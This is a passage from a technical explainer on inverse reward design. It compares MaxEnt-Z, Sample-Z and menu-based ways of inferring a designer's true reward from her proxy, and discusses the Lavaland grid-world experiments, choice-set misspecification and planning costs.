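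MaxEnt-Z deliberately models Alice as such a demonstrator, even though she isn't one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites earlier findings that inferring rewards from behaviour can be very brittle when the assumed model of the person is wrong. The mismatch matters more for large β, where the two models diverge, than for small β, where they give similar answers.

### A peak at the literal proxy

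The logarithm of the MaxEnt-Z likelihood is β w·φ̃ − β log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ. Its gradient with respect to w is

β (φ̃ − E_w[φ])

where E_w[φ] is the average of the feature counts under the maximum-entropy distribution with weights w. Ziebart and colleagues fit their weights by following this gradient until the two sets of counts match.

In the 2017 model, Rob follows the maximum-entropy distribution. His feature counts under Alice's proxy are then φ̃ = E_w̃[φ], so the gradient of the log likelihood is zero at w = w̃. Because the log likelihood is concave, this point maximizes it. With a flat prior, the most probable true reward is therefore the proxy that Alice wrote, even though the method is meant to stop Rob from taking that proxy literally.

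The posterior also tightens around that point as β grows. The curvature of the log likelihood is −β times the covariance of the feature counts, so the width of the peak is proportional to 1/√β. In the 20-step corridor, a proxy with costs of 0.2 and 0.8 produces about 12.9 dirt steps and 7.1 grass steps on average. Rob's estimate of the difference between the two penalties is centred on 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.47/√β, or 0.1 at β = 20. The features vary less in the three-route example, so the peak is much broader. The standard deviation of the grass penalty there is about 4.5/√β, which is still 0.45 after a hundred imaginary demonstrations.

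Some directions have no peak. Every trajectory in the corridor has 20 steps, so adding the same amount to both penalties changes every trajectory's reward equally. The covariance is zero in that direction, and the posterior there equals the prior. The same is true of the lava weight and of the split between two sensors that always agree in training, so Rob keeps the uncertainty that makes him avoid lava. He loses uncertainty only about terrain he has already seen.

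With an optimal planner, φ̃ is (6, 0), and the gradient cannot reach zero at any finite w because the maximum-entropy distribution always gives some probability to B and C. The likelihood keeps rising as the weights favour A more strongly, up to the edge of the prior. With a flat prior on the unit square, the peak is at the corner where the penalty is 0 for dirt and 1 for grass. At β = 100, the average penalties are about 0.02 for dirt and 0.97 for grass, and a robot that planned with them would accept dozens of extra dirt steps to avoid one step of grass.

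The exact posterior for an optimal planner, by contrast, stays spread over the whole feasible set. The average grass penalty over that set is only four times the average dirt penalty. Alice's actual proxy, with penalties of 0.3 and 0.9, is one point in the set and has no special status.

This would be an unfair benchmark for a noisy planner. If Rob is noisy, a perfectly reliable, grass-averse Alice would write costs of 0 and 1 rather than 0.2 and 0.8, because they send him along A 87% of the time instead of 63%. In the limit of large β, the exact posterior given the milder proxy collapses towards zero penalties, because only an Alice who hardly cares which route he takes would write that proxy. That is arguably a worse inference than taking her at her word. The problem comes from assuming that Alice tunes the size of her numbers to Rob's noise, an assumption that MaxEnt-Z avoids.

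### What speaks for it

MaxEnt-Z doesn't require a proxy space, so the modeller doesn't have to decide which proxies Alice could have written or how to sample them. The modeller still has to choose which trajectories to count. This choice can matter a lot, as the detours and parallel tracks show, but the environment and the horizon usually determine it.

In a small environment, the backward pass also has no sampling error, because it computes the sum over trajectories exactly. In large or continuous environments, this sum has to be estimated too, which *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) calls the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy methods.

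The objective is smooth, and a forward pass after the backward one gives E_w[φ] and hence the gradient. A program can use the gradient to find the most probable reward by gradient ascent or to propose better moves in a Markov chain. For random environments, it should use the exact passes of Snoswell and colleagues, who found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximate the gradient and so learn worse rewards. Plain Sample-Z also has a smooth, concave log likelihood, and its gradient needs no new planning, so smoothness is a limited advantage. Only the candidate term introduces kinks, which occur with an optimal planner at weights where the candidate's best route changes.

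Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more basic argument. A proxy reward, they say, is merely a statement about what behaviour is good in the training environment, so it isn't surprising that replacing the proxy with its behaviour approximates inverse reward design. This is right about the numerator, where the exact posterior also uses Alice's proxy only through φ̃, but it doesn't settle what belongs in the normalizing constant. Two designers whose proxies produce the same behaviour have made the same statement about what is good, but how much Rob should conclude from it depends on which other proxies each could have written, and a list of trajectories doesn't contain that information.

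## Restricting the designer to a small set of proxies

Z̃(w) is hard to compute because Alice could have written almost any reward. Mindermann and colleagues remove the integral by changing her task. In their method, Active Inverse Reward Design, Rob shows Alice a short menu M of proxies, and she picks the one that would make him behave best in the training environment. The normalizing constant becomes a sum over the menu:

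Z_M(w) = Σ_{v in M} exp(β w·φ_v)

Rob can compute this sum exactly. But one choice from a small set of proxies usually reveals little, so he asks a series of questions and multiplies the likelihoods of the answers.

### From a pool to a menu

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a pool of proxies uniformly from the proxy space. Mindermann and colleagues used 100.
2. Plan for each one in the training environment and store sample trajectories.
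3. Start a menu with a random proxy from the pool. Add proxies one at a time, always choosing the one that gives the menu the greatest expected information gain.
4. When Alice picks a proxy, multiply each candidate's probability by exp(β w·φ̃)/Z_M(w), rescale, and return to step 3.

All the planning happens in step 2, as in plain Sample-Z, so Alice never waits for the planner. A pool of 100 proxies contains about 75 million possible menus of five, but building a menu one proxy at a time requires scoring fewer than 400 menus.

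The expected information gain is how much Alice's answer will reduce Rob's uncertainty about the true reward, on average. It equals his uncertainty about which proxy she will pick, minus the uncertainty about her pick that would remain if he knew the true reward. That remaining uncertainty comes from her unreliability in choosing, so resolving it doesn't help him infer the reward.

For the three equally likely candidates of the running example at β = 2, with one proxy for each route on the menu, the values in bits are:

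| Routes on the menu | Uncertainty about her answer | Part due to her unreliability | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.978 | 0.553 | 0.424 |
| A, C | 0.996 | 0.369 | 0.627 |
| B, C | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.391 |
| A, B, C | 1.524 | 0.912 | 0.612 |

If Rob chose the pair whose answer he could predict least well, he would choose B and C, the least informative pair. The best menu leaves out B. Adding B to A and C gives Alice another way to make a mistake, and here that loses slightly more information than the extra option provides.

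Adding proxies one at a time can miss the best menu. If the randomly chosen first proxy produces B, the best partner is A, and Rob gets 0.424 bits instead of 0.627. In experiments by Mindermann and colleagues, though, this method did as well as searching 10,000 random menus.

The designer model also treats each answer as an independent draw. If Alice picks A over C, the most informative of the four menus to offer next is A and C again. A second identical answer raises the grass-averse posterior from 0.710 to 0.857. A real designer would probably repeat her first answer whatever her reasons, so Rob would become more confident without learning anything.

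### Why a small pool is enough

A pool of 100 proxies leaves out nearly all of the proxy space but often few of the behaviours, because many proxies produce the same behaviour. In the running example, the chance that 100 draws all miss route A is less than one in a trillion. A behaviour that 1% of proxies produce is missing from about 37% of pools.

Missing a behaviour does less harm here than in Sample-Z, because the normalizing constant only has to cover the proxies Alice saw. If no proxy in the pool produces behaviour A, Rob can't ask about A, but he draws no false conclusion from its absence. The pool also doesn't restrict the candidates for the true reward, which can come from a much larger set.

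Small menus can also reveal preferences that one choice from the full set can't. If Alice is perfectly reliable and picks B from all three routes, Rob learns that her grass penalty g lies between d and 2d, where d is her dirt penalty. He can then ask her to choose between A and C, both worse than B, to learn whether g is above or below 1.5d. In general, a perfectly reliable choice from n proxies has n possible outcomes, whereas pairwise comparisons can distinguish up to n! orderings.

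Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with a flight-shopping assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, a $7 nonstop flight is the best choice, and she gets the assistant to book it without penalizing overnight flights. The assistant then offers her two rewards that ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

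### Experiments with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two small domains. In the first, the agent chooses one of 100 flights, each with 20 random features. The second is a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects. The agent has to approach some objects and avoid others, and the features are its distances to them. The agent asked 20 questions about one training environment, then planned in 100 new environments using the average reward under its posterior. The experimenters measured its regret in the new environments.

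Most experiments used a million candidate true rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. To compare menus with ordinary inverse reward design, Mindermann and colleagues let the designer choose from the entire candidate set, so every candidate also served as a proxy. With a million candidates, this would have required solving a million planning problems and computing a trillion exponentials, so they reduced the set to 10,000.

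Letting the designer choose from the full set of proxies gave lower regret after the first question, but smaller, randomly chosen menus gave lower regret after as few as five questions. By then the agent had mostly identified the best behaviour in training and had more to learn from comparisons between worse ones. In a separate test with menus of five proxies, menus chosen by information gain did substantially better than random ones, especially in later questions.

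The experiments simulated the designers by sampling answers from the same exponential model that the agent assumed, with the same β of 0.5. Comparing 10,000 options is no harder for a simulated designer than comparing two. Mindermann and colleagues expect real people to be more accurate with short menus, which would favour their method, but they did not test this. For comparison, they also repeated the choice from the full set 20 times, although a designer would normally write only one reward.

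A later replication, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), used a 12 × 12 grid and a way of choosing menus that takes less computation. The agent came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward, because one environment doesn't test every feature. It did find the true reward when the simulated designer answered the same menu separately in several environments. In one configuration, this took a single menu and ten answers. When the designer gave one answer for the whole batch of environments, the posterior failed to settle on a reward.

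Choosing from a menu of proxies also can't show how the designer values lava if the training environment has none. Mindermann and colleagues therefore suggested choosing environments as well as menus. He and Dragan choose environments by expected information gain, looking one step ahead. To predict the designer's response with little computation, they assume she will write the true reward.

### Sliders instead of lists

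Two rewards that differ in many weights can be hard to compare, because some of the differences favour one and some the other. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also designed feature queries, in which Alice sets one, two or three weights while the program fixes the rest. She can move a slider and watch the agent's behaviour change.

A slider offers infinitely many proxies, so the constant would again be an integral. The program avoids this by allowing each free weight only a few values: nine if one weight is free, five each if two are, and three each if three are. The menus then contain 9, 25 or 27 proxies, and the constant is still a short sum. Alice can use a finer slider than the one in the program's calculations, but the sum then only approximates the constant for the options she had.

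The fixed weights determine whether a question is useful. Suppose Rob fixes the grass penalty at 0.6 and offers nine evenly spaced dirt penalties from 0 to 1. Three of them produce route A, two produce B and four produce C. If he fixes the grass penalty at 0 instead, every positive dirt penalty produces C, so moving the slider almost never changes the route.

The program tunes the fixed weights by gradient descent from a good random starting point. The rewards it tries are not in the pool, so it has no stored trajectories for them and must plan for each one. With one free weight, trying each of the 20 features with 20 random settings and 20 gradient steps, at nine solves each, requires about 7,200 solves per question. At one second per solve, Alice would wait two hours. Mindermann and colleagues needed at most a few seconds on one graphics processor because their planner was extremely fast.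 Setting the fixed weights to zero and optimizing only the choice of free weight took less computation and still worked well in their tests.

Feature queries also worked when the true reward was more complicated than any available proxy. In one experiment, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of interaction terms, while all the proxies were linear. This is possible because the likelihood uses only the behaviour a proxy produces. When the agent wrongly assumed the true reward was also linear, it became confident but still had high regret in the test environments.

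Other active methods ask people to compare two trajectories directly, so the constant has two terms and needs no planning. Merker, Walker and Bobu (*Asking Smarter Questions*, 2026) use the same information criterion to choose pairs from a bank of 50,000 simulated robot-arm motions. Mindermann and colleagues argue that reward menus are better because the space of rewards is usually smaller than the space of trajectories, and because a trajectory that is optimal for some reward is easier to understand than a random one.

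### When the assumed menu is wrong

The sum over the menu is the right normalizing constant only if Alice chose from that menu. Rob knows which proxies he showed her, but not whether she considered them all. If she wrote her proxy freely, any short menu he uses to interpret it is a guess.

The three-route example shows how much a missing option matters. Suppose Alice chose from a menu with one proxy for each route, but Rob leaves one of them out of his constant. At β = 2:

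| Route she chose | Menu Rob assumes | Grass-averse | Low-cost | Dirt-averse | Rob's uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C (correct) | 0.765 | 0.234 | 0.0003 | 0.79 |
| A | A, B | 0.673 | 0.324 | 0.003 | 0.94 |
| A | A, C | 0.710 | 0.290 | 0.0002 | 0.87 |
| B | A, B, C (correct) | 0.266 | 0.601 | 0.133 | 1.34 |
| B | A, B | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.565 | 1.32 |
| B | B, C | 0.611 | 0.333 | 0.055 | 1.19 |

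If Alice chose A, leaving out B or C makes Rob less certain but doesn't change which candidate ranks first. If she chose B, leaving out A or C changes the ranking and makes him more certain. B is a compromise, so passing over A is evidence against grass aversion, and passing over C is evidence against dirt aversion. When Rob leaves out A, only the evidence against dirt aversion remains, and he concludes that Alice is probably grass-averse.

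Rob can safely shorten a menu if he does it at random. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) explains a 1978 theorem by the economist Daniel McFadden about people who choose from more options than a researcher can process. The researcher keeps the chosen option and a random sample of the others. The ordinary formula still gives estimates that converge to the truth as choices accumulate, provided that every option in the reduced set would have been equally likely to lead to that set if the person had chosen it. With ten options, keeping the chosen one and two random others meets this condition, because the probability is 1/36 whichever option in the set was chosen. If the researcher favours some options when sampling, he or she has to multiply each exponential by the probability of drawing the set given that option was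 chosen.

Sample-Z with He and Dragan's observed-proxy term meets this condition too, if the proxies are independent draws from the proxy space. One unlucky draw can still mislead Rob, as the rows for route B show. The theorem also assumes that Alice could choose from the whole set.

### Too large or too small

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when that assumption fails. Its opening example is a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy package was the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper one will infer that she likes flashy packaging.

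They tested such errors with demonstrations in four 20 × 20 grids. A simulated person picked the best trajectory from one random set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real set, so a negative value means that the error helped. Each row below summarizes 24 runs:

| Set the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Typical effect on the robot | Mean regret |
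|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the real one | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | Mixed | 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret. This is why the first two rows mirror each other. When both orders are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

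The median regret was zero in every row, so the large mean in the last row comes from a few runs with high regret, the worst almost 25. These happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes. For example, suppose a grass-averse Alice can choose only between C and a fourth route D, which has six grass steps and was produced by a proxy that rewards grass, and she picks C. If Rob knows these were her options, he gives the grass-averse candidate a probability of 0.427. If he thinks she chose from A, B and C, that probability falls to 0.012, and the dirt-averse candidate gets 0.702.

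Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, because that makes the disastrous case less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their main example, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't avoid spilling coffee. A robot that assumes she could have kept the cup upright infers that she wanted to spill it. They prove that, for a perfectly reliable person, too large a set can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, whereas too small a set at worst leaves it with its prior. In their study with ten people, a robot that compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler motions had lower error and regret than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything.

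The two papers also disagree about how a small set affects the robot's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey found, in their proof and in simulations, that too small a set makes the robot underconfident, but Freedman and colleagues found that it makes the robot overconfident. Both can happen. If the person is perfectly reliable, removing an option can only add to the rewards consistent with their choice. At a finite β, removing one of two options that pull the posterior in opposite directions can make it narrower, as it did when Alice chose B. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that Rob will avoid overconfidence at β = 2.

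He also can't easily find the real set by watching Alice. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that, if a person has one good and one bad option and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that 50 demonstrations will include the bad one. Guevara proves that a person's past choices can serve as the set when the options and preferences stay the same, but in his simulations the method fails when the options' attributes vary. Alice's past choices would be her earlier drafts, and using them would require each draft to be an independent attempt at the same problem, with no learning from the previous one.

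Rob can partly control what Alice considers by asking her questions directly. Merker and colleagues tell people which features the robot is uncertain about, and their likelihood assumes that the answer depends only on those features. In their user study, these explanations significantly improved the reward that the robot recovered. The likelihood is wrong if a person ignores the explanation, but the robot no longer has to guess what they were supposed to compare.

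## What the Lavaland experiment tested

When the designer writes her proxy freely instead of choosing it from a list, Rob has to approximate the normalizing constant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their two approximations, Sample-Z and MaxEnt-Z, in a grid world called Lavaland. They counted how often Rob touched lava, a measure that depends only weakly on how accurate the constant is.

### Four ways to miss the lava

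Rob moves in the four compass directions across dirt, grass and lava towards a target. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, with the same ratio of dirt to grass as in training. The map generator makes neighbouring cells more likely to match, so terrain tends to come in patches. It also penalizes maps that differ from the intended mix, which keeps the amount of lava similar across test maps.

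Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran four versions:

| Condition | Features of each cell | Alice's proxy | Problem in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Random weights | The lava weight made no difference in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors with three indicators each: dirt, grass, target | Random weights | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
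| Raw observations | 50 numbers, no indicators | A linear fit to 1,000 example cells | The fit gives lava an arbitrary reward |
| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers | Fixed rewards for the output of a terrain classifier | The classifier labels lava as dirt, grass or target |

In the last two conditions, each terrain has its own Gaussian distribution over the 50 numbers, and every cell draws its features from its terrain's distribution. Alice wants to give the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2.

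The proxies in the first two conditions were chosen at random, without regard to the true reward, which is what the designer model predicts for β = 0. An agent that interprets them with a positive β will infer intentions that no designer had. The results therefore can't show whether the posterior concentrates near the reward a designer wants.

### Planning for the worst reward in a sample

Rob needs a way to turn his posterior into a path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of candidate rewards w_i from the approximate posterior and plan for the worst one. They can take the worst case once for the whole trajectory:

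maximize over ξ: min_i w_i·φ(ξ)

or separately at every state s_t along it:

maximize over ξ: Σ_t min_i w_i·φ(s_t)

The per-step version is easy to compute. The program gives each cell the lowest reward any sample assigns to it, then plans as usual. The per-trajectory version can't be split into a reward for each cell, so it needs a different method, such as linear programming.

The two can disagree about lava. Suppose Rob has two posterior samples. Sample 1 penalizes dirt by 0.8 per step and *rewards* lava by 0.5. Sample 2 penalizes dirt by 0.1 and lava by 4. Rob can take a shortcut with two dirt steps and one lava step, or a detour with six dirt steps.

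| Route | Reward under sample 1 | Reward under sample 2 | Worst case per trajectory | Worst case per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through lava | −1.1 | −4.2 | −4.2 | −5.6 |
| Detour on dirt | −4.8 | −0.6 | −4.8 | −4.8 |

With one worst case per trajectory, Rob crosses the lava. Sample 2 penalizes lava heavily but dirt only slightly, and sample 1 penalizes dirt so heavily that the detour scores even worse than the lava. With a worst case per step, Rob combines the dirt penalty from sample 1 with the lava penalty from sample 2 and takes the detour. A third sample with penalties of 0.8 for dirt and 4 for lava would make the per-trajectory planner avoid the lava too.

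Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planners in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions. The biggest difference came from whether the planner took the worst case per step or per trajectory, and the per-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect that approximate inference is the reason. The per-step version can use different samples to capture the worst case for different terrains, while the per-trajectory version needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

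Suppose there are three terrains, and each posterior sample has a 20% chance of being pessimistic enough about any given terrain, independently of the others. With 20 samples, there is a 97% chance that every terrain has at least one sample that is pessimistic enough about it, but only a 15% chance that at least one sample is pessimistic enough about all three.

Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the per-step planner is also more conservative by design. If the two samples in the table were the entire exact posterior, the per-trajectory planner would still cross the lava and the per-step planner would still go around it. Repeating the comparison with many more samples would help separate the two explanations, since a gap caused by too few samples should shrink.

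### The choice of zero point

Under worst-case planning, adding the same features to every option can change which one Rob chooses, even though it doesn't change which has the highest expected reward. Suppose Rob has the same two samples and must step onto either dirt or lava. If he measures rewards relative to lava, the lava step scores 0 and the dirt step scores −1.3 at worst, so he steps into the lava. If he measures them relative to dirt, the dirt step scores 0 and the lava step scores −3.9 at worst, so he steps onto the dirt. He prefers whichever option he has set to zero, unless every sample favours the other one.

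Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tried three reference points. The first was the initial state, which makes Rob tend to stay where he is when he is very uncertain. The second was the logarithm of the maximum-entropy constant, which turns a trajectory's score into its log probability. The third, the average feature counts from training, performed best. It makes Rob try to repeat the kind of behaviour that Alice's proxy produced in training.

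That reference point can keep Rob out of lava without any inference. Suppose 90% of his training steps were on dirt and 10% on grass, and he learns nothing from the proxy about the weights, so each could still be anything from −1 to 1. Relative to the training average, the worst possible score is −2 for a lava step, −1.8 for a grass step and −0.2 for a dirt step. He avoids lava because it is unlike anything he did in training. (He would be equally wary of the target, which also scores −2.)

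### The results

Rob touched lava less often with inverse reward design than when following the proxy literally. Results with raw observations were similar to those in the two conditions with terrain indicators. Every method did much worse with classifier features.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the rates in a bar chart without giving the values. In their discussion, they compare inverse reward design with literal optimization but don't rank Sample-Z against MaxEnt-Z. They also don't report β, the size of the grid, or how many proxies Sample-Z drew. The lack of β in particular would make a difference between the two approximations hard to interpret, because MaxEnt-Z departs further from the designer model as β grows.

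The lava rate also doesn't measure whether the robot reaches the target, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do show example runs in which their robot avoids the lava and reaches the target. They acknowledge that a risk-averse robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

In Liampas's 12 × 12 grid, the risk-averse planner earned less than an ordinary planner while the agent was still uncertain about the true reward, though its rewards had lower variance under the posterior. Among the risk-averse rules he compared, subtracting the variance from the expected reward, with a coefficient of 1, gave the best results for both regret and variance. In a version with new features in each batch of environments, much like lava appearing after training, the risk-averse planner had about half the variance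 of the ordinary one.

### Why a bad constant can pass

In the side-effects condition, the training likelihood does not depend on the lava weight, whether Rob uses the exact constant, Sample-Z, MaxEnt-Z or no constant.

In the three-route example, suppose each of the three candidates comes in two equally likely versions, one that rewards lava by 1 and one that penalizes it by 1. At β = 2, the grass-averse posterior ranges from 0.231 without a constant to 0.959 with plain Sample-Z and the unlucky sample B, C, C, C, but the probability that lava is bad stays at 0.5. If Rob draws ten posterior samples, the chance that none of them penalizes lava is about one in a thousand, whichever constant he uses. He would pass the lava test even if his program used the misprinted candidate term without β.

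The constant can still affect the lava rate by changing the penalties for terrain Rob has seen. Suppose the worst lava weight in his samples is −1, and avoiding one lava step takes six extra dirt steps. If every sample has a dirt penalty of 0.1, the detour's penalty is 0.6, which is less than the lava's penalty of 1, so he takes the detour. If one sample is grass-averse, the worst dirt penalty rises to 0.2 and the detour's penalty to 1.2, so he crosses the lava.

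But worst-case planning hides most of this effect too. Ten samples almost always include a grass-averse reward with the exact constant, and they still do 93% of the time without any constant. Rob would usually take the same path either way, because the planner uses only the most pessimistic sample and ignores how common it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the planner that was most robust to approximate inference, which also made errors in that inference harder to detect.

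In the reward-hacking condition, the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two sensors' weights for each terrain. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the difference between the two weights is independent of their sum, so no error in the normalizing constant can affect the posterior over the difference.

Omitting the constant matters more under a bounded prior. Suppose each sensor's target weight lies between 0 and 1, and Rob omits the constant. Every route reaches the target, so the numerator pushes both weights towards 1. At β = 20 they average 0.95 each, leaving him little doubt that a cell is valuable if one sensor reports a target. With the exact constant, or with either Sample-Z or MaxEnt-Z, the target's contribution cancels, so both weights stay uniform and Rob keeps his doubts about the sensors. A program without a constant might fail this condition, so the results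 are slightly better evidence that there was some calibration than that either approximation was accurate.

### How far this reaches with 50 features

With raw observations, the reward for lava is a weighted sum of its 50 features, so no single weight determines it. Training may provide some information about each of those weights.

If every cell had exactly the average features of its terrain, Rob's training behaviour would depend on at most three numbers, the rewards of dirt, grass and the target. At least 47 of the 50 directions in weight space would have no effect on the likelihood. Lava's reward would depend on some of those directions unless its average features were a linear combination of the other three terrains' features. Rob would then stay uncertain about lava under any normalizing constant, as he does with indicator features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their result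 this way, saying that rewards that would implicitly penalize lava are as likely as the one Alice specified.

In the experiment, though, features vary between cells of the same terrain. Two paths across dirt can therefore have different feature counts, and with enough paths the differences can cover all 50 directions. Every weight then has some effect on the likelihood, and the constant can change how uncertain Rob is about lava.

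The effect could be large under MaxEnt-Z, which concentrates around the literal proxy as β grows. Suppose the cells in the earlier corridor, which is two cells wide and 20 steps long, differ along one direction in weight space only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that Rob is about equally likely to step onto either cell, and that his prior for the weight in this direction has a standard deviation of 1. Under MaxEnt-Z, the posterior standard deviation falls to roughly 0.71 at β = 10 and 0.30 at β = 100. With a lava indicator, it would stay at 1 for every β. If lava differs from the other terrains mainly in this direction, noise in the dirt and grass removes most of Rob's doubt about lava at β = 100.

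The raw-observation condition is therefore a somewhat better test of the constant than the conditions with indicators. Rob's success there suggests that neither approximation removed too much of his uncertainty, at whatever β the experiment used.

The literal robot did worse with classifier features because the classifier has to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and a single cell labeled as target is enough to attract the robot. If a map has five lava cells, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of being labeled as target, there is an 87% chance that at least one is.

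Inverse reward design did worse with classifier features because the candidate rewards didn't match the proxy. Rob plans his training behaviour in terrain already labelled by the classifier, which is a nonlinear function of the 50 features, but his candidate rewards are linear in the raw features. Alice's proxy gives the same value to every cell with the same label. A linear reward can match her three values on average, but it generally varies between those cells. The inference has to find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward is. With raw observations, Alice's proxy is itself linear, so a candidate can match it exactly. The restriction to linear rewards could therefore cause a high lava rate with classifier features even if the normalizing constant were exact.

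### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would compare each approximate posterior with an exact one. To make the exact posterior computable, the test would need a training environment with few enough behaviours to list, a known share of the proxy space for each behaviour, and a finite set of candidate rewards. The comparison could use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two posteriors' probabilities. This distance is 0 when the posteriors are identical and 1 when no candidate has positive probability under both.

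The three-route example is small enough for this test:

| Constant | Distance at β = 2 | Distance at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-Z | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| Sample-Z from B, C, C, C, with candidate term | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Sample-Z from B, C, C, C, no extra term | 0.143 | 0.098 |
| No constant | 0.584 | 0.853 |

Rob would be equally uncertain about lava in all four rows. At β = 2, MaxEnt-Z is closer to the exact posterior than Sample-Z with the candidate term, but it is further away at β = 5, so the test has to cover a range of β. It should also repeat Sample-Z with many random samples, since B, C, C, C is an unlucky sample.

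A behavioural test could be more informative than the lava rate if it measured something the constant strongly affects, such as how many steps on dirt Rob will take to avoid one step on grass. The proxies would have to come from a designer whose true reward is known, so the experimenter could compute the regret.

No published replication of Lavaland appears to report the distance to an exact posterior. The closest follow-up with public code is Liampas's project, which builds on the code from Active Inverse Reward Design. He measured regret and variance, and his simulated designer chose from sets of five proxies, so the code had no integral to approximate.

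## Planning cost and larger environments

Planning in a grid world like Lavaland takes milliseconds. In many other environments it takes much longer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call planning a bottleneck during inference. With N sampled proxies, E training environments and a time c for one solve, the total for Sample-Z is

(N + 1) × E × c

where the extra 1 is for Alice's own proxy. The candidate term adds a solve in every environment at each of the sampler's T steps, so the total becomes (N + 1 + T) × E × c.

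The figures below are illustrative and assume 1,000 proxies, a chain of 100,000 steps and a single machine. A solve takes 5 milliseconds in the grid world. In the second row, Rob has to train a policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error), which takes 5 hours for each reward.

| Planner | 1 environment | 10 environments | 1 environment, with candidate term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 5 milliseconds | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |
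| Trained policy, 5 hours | 209 days | 5.7 years | 58 years |

Without the candidate term, the solves for the sampled proxies are independent, so 1,001 machines could finish them in 5 hours. With the term, each step of the chain can start only after the previous one finishes, so a chain of 100,000 steps takes 57 years however many machines are used. Rob could run many shorter chains in parallel, but each needs a warm-up before its samples are usable, and a warm-up of 1,000 steps would take 208 days.

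### More features, smaller shares

Extra features also raise N, because they split the proxy space among more behaviours. Imagine several copies of the three-route environment in a row, each with its own two terrains, and a designer who wants route A in every copy. Only a quarter of the proxy space produces A in the first copy, a sixteenth produces it in the first two, and so on:

| Features | Behaviours | Share of A throughout | Proxies for a 95% chance of drawing it | At 5 milliseconds | At 5 hours |
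|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 11 | 0.06 seconds | 2.3 days |
| 6 | 27 | 0.016 | 191 | 1 second | 40 days |
| 10 | 243 | 0.001 | 3,067 | 15 seconds | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 59,049 | one in a million | 3.1 million | 4.4 hours | 1,800 years |

The shares don't always shrink this fast. If Rob had to choose between 20 routes of equal length, each entirely on a different terrain, he would take the one with the smallest penalty, and each route would have a share of 1/20. Features that never vary in training, such as lava, don't change the shares.

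### A robot arm with four features

Two studies applied inverse reward design beyond grid worlds. Ratner and colleagues used a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm in a household scene with a table, a vase and a person, and planned its motion with TrajOpt, a program that improves a whole trajectory by numerical optimization. The reward's four features measured how close the arm's hand came to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

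Sixty people recruited online set the four weights with sliders. They saw the trajectory that a hidden true reward produced and tried to make the arm follow a similar one. Each person did this both with a separate reward for each environment and with a single reward for all of them. For the separate rewards, the program inferred a posterior using a sampled normalizing constant and planned with the posterior mean.

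Separate design led to significantly lower regret in new environments than following the single reward literally. It also took less time, and people found it easier. Averaged over this study and the earlier grid-world study with 30 people, regret fell by 69.8% and design time by 51.4%.

Separate design still had significantly lower regret when the program ran the same kind of inference on the single reward. Both sides of that comparison used the same approximation, so it shows an advantage of separate design but gives little evidence about the accuracy of the constant. The grid-world study gives more direct evidence, because inference there lowered the regret of the single reward too. However, all the participants were copying a trajectory they had seen, and Ratner and colleagues note that a real designer has to come up with the behaviour herself.

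Separate design can also make the constant easier to estimate. If Alice writes one reward for each of five copies of Rob's environment, each copy has two features and needs about 11 proxies, or about 55 solves in total. If she writes a single reward for all five copies and Rob models it as one choice, the problem has ten features. He then needs about 3,000 proxies, as the table shows, each solved in five environments, or about 15,000 solves in total.

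In another grid-world experiment, with 80 people, Ratner and colleagues varied how many rewards would produce the desired path. People worked faster when many rewards would produce it, but the inferred reward had lower regret when few would. This fits the exact formula, in which a perfectly reliable designer's choice of a behaviour with share μ has a likelihood ratio of 1/μ. Rob therefore tends to learn the most from environments where his sample is most likely to miss the best behaviour.

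### Driving with six features

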